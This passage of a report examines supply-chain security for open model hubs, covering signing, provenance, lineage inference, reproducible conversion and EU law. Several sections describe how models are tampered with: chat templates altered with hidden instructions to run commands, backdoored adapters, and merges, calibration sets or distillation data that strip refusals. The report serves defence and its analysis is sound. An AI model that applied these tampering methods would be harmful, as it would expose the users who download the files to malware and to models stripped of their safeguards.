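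A template check would fit easily into Hugging Face's existing scan of each commit. It could have run on the trojan campaign's malicious templates as soon as the attacker swapped them in.

Düzgün has released a free tool that finds such templates and hidden programs in GGUF files without running them. It can also rebuild a clean file with the weights unchanged. Düzgün warns that antivirus programs don't detect the form of the trojan found in one of the models. People who downloaded a file before Hugging Face disabled its repository therefore can't rely on an ordinary virus scan.

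### Ollama and other hubs

When Hugging Face removes a model, copies on other hubs remain. Cornelißen recognised the malicious copy on Ollama from its published fingerprint, without downloading the file. Ollama could have made the same comparison automatically. Checking uploads against a shared list of known malicious files would raise almost no false alarms, but anyone could avoid a match by changing the file slightly.

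The incident doesn't show which checks Ollama runs on uploads, or whether it runs any. None of the scanning studies described here covers Civitai, Kaggle (Google's data-science site) or ModelScope (a Chinese model hub), so they can't be used to rank these hubs by safety. Hubs may also mean different things when they say a file has been "scanned". A useful comparison would establish whether each hub checks for malware, hostile code in model files and hidden instructions in templates, and whether it blocks the download when it finds any of these.

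## Provenance controls and what each would have stopped

Provenance is verifiable information about who made a file, what they made it from and whether anyone has changed it since. Provenance controls help a user decide whether to trust a file's source, and they can stop some attacks that no scanner of the file's contents would detect. They help much less when the file's rightful publisher is the one who weakened the model's safeguards.

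### Hashes, manifests and signatures

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length, called a hash. The same file always gives the same hash, while changing a single character gives a completely different one. With a modern function such as SHA-256, nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same hash.

Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* explains how this works for models. A program hashes every file in the repository and lists each file's path and hash in a manifest. Suppose a publisher makes a manifest for four files, and someone later adds one sentence to the chat template. (These hashes are invented and shortened.)

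| File | Hash in the manifest | Hash of the downloaded file |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | 9f3a…c1 | 9f3a…c1 |
| Tokenizer | 41d7…08 | 41d7…08 |
| Chat template | b26e…5f | 03c9…e4 |
| Configuration | e80b…72 | e80b…72 |

If each file has its own hash, the user can see when only the template has changed. A GGUF file has one hash for everything inside it, so a mismatch shows that something changed but not which part.

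An attacker who can replace the template can probably replace the manifest too. The publisher therefore signs the manifest M with a private key, which only the publisher has:

s = Sign(private key, H(M))

Here H(M) is the manifest's hash and s is the signature. Anyone can check s with the matching public key. If the attacker updates the manifest to match the new template, H(M) changes and the old signature no longer verifies.

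The attacker can still sign the new manifest with a different key, and that signature will be valid, so users have to check whose signature it is. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* introduces a program that requires users to name the signer they expect.

A valid signature proves that the holder of a key signed exactly these files. It doesn't prove that the files are safe, because someone who trains a backdoored adapter can sign it too. It also can't prove that the developer uploaded the right model. OpenSSF, the Open Source Security Foundation, points out that nothing on the hubs shows whether an uploaded model matches what came out of training.

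### Signing in practice

Publishers who sign with a permanent key have to protect it for years. Sigstore, a free signing service, avoids this by letting people log in with an existing account and issuing them a short-lived certificate for one signing. As *Sentry* (2025) describes, Sigstore also records the signer's identity and signature in a public log, so people can check whether someone has signed files in their name.

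*An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a common format for model signatures, developed with Google, Nvidia and the security company HiddenLayer. Publishers can sign with Sigstore or with a key they manage themselves. Once they have installed the program, signing takes only one command.

Some large organisations have adopted the format. NVIDIA has signed all its own models in its NGC catalogue since March 2025, according to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. OpenSSF has worked with Kaggle on building signing into the hub without making publishing harder.

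Fewer people check the signatures. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026) reports that operators still have to set up the check by hand when their servers download a model. Guidance from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI (2026) has separate sections for model producers and users, which makes sense because a signature only helps if the user checks it. Fogel and colleagues report that compressed models in the GGUF format circulate with no signature to check and no record of who has handled them.

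Hugging Face's *Hub documentation* explains how publishers can sign each set of changes with their own key, after which the hub marks the changes as verified. They need to install a separate program and add the key to their profile. Since June 2026, according to Hugging Face's *Changelog* (2026), publishers can also upload from an automated build system without storing an access key there, which removes one key that could be stolen.

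A "verified" mark can mean different things on different sites. On Google's Vertex AI platform, a green tick beside a Hugging Face model meant that Google had confirmed the model would run there. In *Model Namespace Reuse*, Saraf and Balassiano (2025) found models with this tick whose publishers had deleted their Hugging Face accounts.

### Reused account names and pinned versions

A deleted Hugging Face account is a security problem because programs usually request a model by its account name and model name. After an owner deletes an account, anyone can register its name. A program that still requests the old model then receives whatever the new owner has uploaded under that name.

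Users may notice that an account was deleted, because downloads of its models fail until someone else registers the name. They get no such warning if the original owner first transferred the model to another account, because Hugging Face redirects requests to the new address and downloads keep working after the old account is deleted. But if someone else registers the old account name and uploads a model with the same name, the redirect ends and users receive that model instead.

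Saraf and Balassiano, of the security company Palo Alto Networks, registered abandoned Hugging Face account names and showed that Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry would run their code. They also found thousands of open-source projects that referred to names anyone could claim. They don't describe any attacks by criminals. Google now checks daily for models whose owners' accounts no longer exist and blocks their deployment, but this doesn't protect people who download directly from Hugging Face.

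Users can protect themselves by pinning a version. They add to the download request an identifier that the hub's version-control system computed from the repository's contents and history. A new owner's repository doesn't contain that version, so the download fails instead of delivering a different model.

Pinning requires one extra setting per model and some maintenance. A pinned copy of gpt-oss, for example, would not have received OpenAI's correction to the chat template until the user chose a newer version. Pinning also keeps a bad file in place. For important systems, Saraf and Balassiano recommend checking the model and then keeping a private copy, which also protects against the original disappearing.

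Hugging Face could solve the problem for everyone by never reissuing the name of an account that had published models. This would probably be very little work for the hub, although a few newcomers would have to choose a different name.

### Declared base models

Publishers can use a model's metadata to name its base model or the models merged to make it. Hugging Face uses these declarations to sort models, and since May 2026 visitors have been able to show only original base models.

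Most publishers leave this information out. Lan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *TensorDex*, examined all 2,751,212 model repositories on Hugging Face in March 2026 and found that 74.2% had no usable lineage record. The share was 54.3% among the most downloaded fifth of models and above 88% among those below the 40th percentile in downloads. Original models have no base to declare, but they are too rare to explain the gap, since Lan and colleagues put fine-tuned models at 99.6% of the total.

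The records that do exist are often wrong, because people copy metadata from other repositories or edit it carelessly. Incomplete records can mislead too. *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* gives the example of a model that someone fine-tuned and someone else then quantized. If the fine-tuning label is missing, an auditor can see that the models are related but can't see the fine-tuning, the step most likely to have changed the model's refusals.

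Model descriptions can fill some of the gaps. *Auditing a Model-Hub Benchmark* (2026) tested a simple program that ranks the model names in a description by order of appearance. Even without the structured metadata, its first choice was the correct base model in 54.2% of 2,055 cases, compared with 44.2% for a method that learned from a graph of connections between models. The test could include only models whose base is known, so their descriptions are probably better than average. It is also weak evidence about merges, because 94% of the cases were fine-tuned models.

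### Inferring lineage from the model itself

Researchers can also look for related models by comparing weights, because a fine-tuned model's weights usually stay close to those of its base. One measure is the share of stored bits that differ. For example, 01101100 and 01101001 differ in two of eight bits, or 25%. A low share across a whole weight matrix suggests a common origin.

Comparing every model on a hub this way is impractical. For n models, the number of pairs is

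n(n − 1)/2

which comes to about 3.8 trillion for the repositories that Lan and colleagues counted, and each comparison means reading gigabytes of data. Their system makes a compact fingerprint of each matrix and estimates the differences from the fingerprints alone. They built it to save storage, and it reduced the space needed for 2,890 models by 70.5%. They did not test it as a way to identify a model's parent, but it suggests that a hub could afford to search for related weights.

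The closest match isn't necessarily the parent. Lan and colleagues found that four randomly chosen matrices in one Qwen model had their best matches in four different models. Two models fine-tuned from the same base can resemble each other more than either resembles the base.

Other methods compare what models write. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models (2025)* examines whether one language model derives from another. If two models give matching answers to the same prompts much more often than unrelated models do, they probably have a common origin. This approach doesn't require access to the weights.

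Developers can also embed a watermark, a hidden signal that identifies a model or its output. Casper and colleagues report that current watermarks for tracing a model's output can become undetectable after quantization, fine-tuning or merging, the most common changes to open-weight models. They also describe cryptographic methods that could prove how a developer trained a model without revealing private details.

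Lineage inference could reveal that a merge includes a model that the publisher forgot to list or concealed. Someone would still have to test whether that model refuses harmful requests.

### Bills of materials and disclosed data

An AI bill of materials is a machine-readable list of what a model consists of, including its datasets, licence and known limitations. In *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026) used an existing tool to generate one for each of 97,940 Hugging Face models with more than 100 downloads. The tool's completeness scores averaged 54 out of 100.

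That average overstates the documents' quality because the tool awards 20 points for basic fields that every document had, such as the format and version number. Information relevant to safeguards was much rarer.

| Information | Share of models (%) |
|---|---|
| Licence | 73.1 |
| Datasets | 39.4 |
| Technical limitations | 16.7 |
| Safety-risk assessment | 9.8 |
| Description with real content | 0.2 |
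| Intended use | 0.0 |

The lowest figures are probably low partly because the tool missed information that publishers had provided. Many model descriptions explain the intended use, so a count of zero across almost 98,000 models suggests that the tool didn't recognise the information. Erfan and colleagues acknowledge that the tool's extraction method may have affected the results.

Generating the list takes almost no effort, but the publisher has to supply the facts. A developer who distilled a model would need to name the teacher, any system message it used, and the source of its prompts. Outsiders can't easily confirm such statements, and if a publisher trains on two datasets but lists only one, the document will still look complete.

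Another gap is that none of the signing and documentation standards examined in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) requires publishers to record which calibration data was used to compress a model.

### Repeating a conversion

The developer's signature covers only the original model, not a compressed copy that someone else made. If the person who compressed the model signs the copy, the signature proves who made it but not that they converted the original faithfully.

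Other people could check the copy by repeating the conversion and comparing hashes. Software projects already do this. More than 96% of packages in Debian, a widely used version of Linux, come out identical when someone else rebuilds them.

Liu and Tsai examined 198 of the 200 most downloaded GGUF repositories in August 2026 and found that none recorded everything needed for such a check. For 148 of them, the full-precision weights and any calibration data were available, at least from the declared base model's page. Only 19 descriptions named the version of the conversion program, and none gave the compiler, processor type or rounding behaviour used to build it.

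Those details matter because computers can round the same calculation differently. Suppose a computer keeps two significant digits and computes 1.3 × 1.3 − 1.6. It gets 0.10 if it rounds 1.69 to 1.7 before subtracting, but 0.09 if it rounds only at the end. Such a tiny difference can make the conversion program choose another scale for a group of weights, which changes the numbers it stores.

Liu and Tsai then tried to reproduce eight files from four repositories by one publisher. Using only the descriptions, they matched one file exactly. The descriptions didn't mention the rounding behaviour or, for some models, that the publisher had stored certain parts at higher precision than usual. After they supplied both details, seven of the eight files matched on one common type of processor. They never found the right settings for the last file, which came from an older version of the program.

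The result is encouraging for new files because a setting that removed most of the rounding differences changed perplexity only from 10.744 to 10.750 in the one model tested, and that change could be due to chance. The developers of llama.cpp, the program behind most GGUF files, had not made the setting the default by September 2026.

GGUF publishers often save the statistics they compute from the calibration texts. When Liu and Tsai recomputed these statistics from the same texts, none of the 186 entries matched exactly, and using the new statistics changed 141 of the model's 335 blocks of weights. Publishers therefore have to share the statistics file itself, not just name the dataset, and include the file's hash in a signed manifest.

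A near match isn't enough, because a small, targeted change can stay within the normal variation between computers, as Liu and Tsai showed. Requiring an exact match can expose tampering during compression, but it won't catch a model prepared in advance to misbehave once compressed, or one that lost refusals because of its calibration set, since both will reproduce exactly.

Publishers pay part of the cost because they have to keep the full-precision version online. Hugging Face sells extra public storage from $12 per terabyte a month, so storing a 14 GB model with 7 billion parameters costs about 17 cents a month, and storing 1,000 of them costs $168. Volunteers or companies would also have to repeat the conversions. Liu and Tsai propose that these volunteers or companies publish their results in a public log, so ordinary users don't have to do the work themselves.

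### Comparing a template with the original

Fogel and colleagues released a tool that extracts the template from a GGUF file and compares it line by line with the developer's version. They suggest that companies run it automatically before deploying any model.

The comparison flags legitimate edits too, such as added safety rules, so Fogel and colleagues consider it impractical for a whole hub. A harmless GGUF file can also differ from the original because its maker converted the model before the developer corrected the template. Comparing the file with every earlier version of the developer's template would prevent this kind of false alarm. Some models, such as merges of models with different templates, may have no single original to compare with.

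A company that uses a dozen models can have an employee approve each template once and save its hash, then review it again only if the hash changes.

### Seven cases

The table shows which controls would affect each of seven ways a user might end up with weaker safeguards. A control not listed in a row would have no effect on that case.

| Case | Controls that could stop it | Controls that could reveal it |
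|---|---|---|
| Altered template in a redistributed model | Accepting only files the developer signed | Template comparison, repeating the whole conversion |
| Backdoored adapter published by its maker | None | None |
| Merge with an ingredient that lacks refusals | None | Declared ingredients, bill of materials, inferred lineage |
| Poor calibration set | None | Disclosed calibration data |
| Contaminated distillation set | None | Disclosed teacher and data, bill of materials |
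| Reused account name | Pinned version, original owner's signature | Missing verified mark |
| Openly removed safeguards | None | Declared or inferred lineage, if a later publisher drops the label |

In five of the seven cases, no provenance control can stop the problem, because the publisher supplied the file they meant to supply. Testing the model's behaviour is the main defence in those cases. A signature may help after someone discovers a backdoored adapter, since it links the adapter to everything else its maker signed.

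Signatures protect against an altered template only if the developer offers a signed file in the format the user needs. Otherwise, a cautious user could download the signed original and compress it themselves, which takes time and requires enough memory.

In the trojan campaign of November 2026, the attacker owned the account, so a signature would have been valid. Someone who had pinned the earliest version would have avoided the malicious template but still had the trojan on their computer. Comparing the later template with the original developer's would have revealed the instruction to run a command.

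The controls that could reveal a problem work only if someone follows up, for example by looking up the models combined in a merge or testing the teacher model that generated a dataset.

### What the law asks of modifiers and hosts

The EU AI Act's requirements for providers of general-purpose AI models include technical documentation, a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, someone who modifies a model becomes a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original.

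Very few modifications come close to the threshold. A common estimate of training compute is 6ND operations, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens. Training a model with 8 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 7.2 × 10²³ operations, so the threshold is a third of that, or 2.4 × 10²³. Fine-tuning the model on 10 million tokens takes about 4.8 × 10¹⁷ operations, 500,000 times fewer than the threshold. Merging models or editing a template involves no training.

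If nobody knows how much compute was used to train the original model, a fixed threshold applies. WilmerHale's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) gives it as a third of 10²³ operations for ordinary models and a third of 10²⁵ for models that present a systemic risk. The fine-tuning in the example used about 1/70,000 of the lower threshold.

The Commission chose a high threshold so that most developers could build on existing models without a heavy burden. This is a reasonable way to limit paperwork, but compute is a poor measure of how much a change affects safeguards. A person can remove a model's refusals without taking on any of these duties. Even modifiers who exceed the threshold have to document only their own changes and new training data.

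Open-source providers are exempt from some of the EU AI Act's documentation duties if they publish the weights and don't charge for the model. They must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. The exemptions don't apply to models with systemic risk, whose providers must also assess and reduce those risks. The Commission presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations.

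According to the FAQ, enforcement, including fines, starts on 2 August 2026, and models released before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The FAQ also states that the guidelines are not binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

The Act defines a provider as whoever develops a model, or has it developed, and places it on the market under their own name. A hub that only stores other people's models is therefore probably not their provider. A separate law, the EU's Digital Services Act, requires hosting services such as hubs to let people report illegal content and to give reasons when they remove something, but it doesn't require them to verify a model's lineage or test its refusals.

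### Which controls are realistic

The ranking below reflects how easily people could adopt each control now, given its cost and the tools available.

| Rank | Control | Who does the work | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Pinned versions | User | Corrections arrive only when the user updates |
| 2 | Template comparison | Company using the model | Someone must review honest edits |
| 3 | Signatures and verified publishers | Publisher, then user or hub | Few programs check signatures automatically |
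| 4 | Declared base models and ingredients | Publisher | Many records are missing or wrong |
| 5 | Repeatable conversion | Publisher and volunteers | Existing files lack the necessary records |
| 6 | Bills of materials and disclosed data | Publisher | Outsiders can't easily confirm the contents |
| 7 | Inferred lineage | Hub or researchers | Similar weights don't prove descent |

The most feasible controls are not always the most useful. Signatures rank high on feasibility but would do nothing about a contaminated distillation set. Disclosing the teacher and its data is one of the few controls that could help, though it ranks low because it takes effort and relies on honesty.

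Hobbyists have good reason to object if a hub makes all of this compulsory. Someone who compresses models for free may not want to write safety assessments or pay to store full-precision copies. Some Hugging Face users have already worried that storage limits would force them to delete compressed versions of large models. If volunteers stopped, users would have fewer versions and might turn to less careful sources.

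The hub could suggest a base model from the configuration file, and conversion programs could record their own version and settings. Publishers would then have only a few facts to confirm, though they would still have to find out which models and data had gone into their release.

Sigstore can expose anonymous publishers because its public log can permanently link a model to the signer's email address. This may put at risk someone who works under a repressive government or wants to keep a hobby private. Such publishers could sign with a key they manage themselves, which OpenSSF's format allows. Users could then see that the same person published several models without learning who that person is. But a new key has no history, so signing a stranger's first upload gives users no more reason to trust it.
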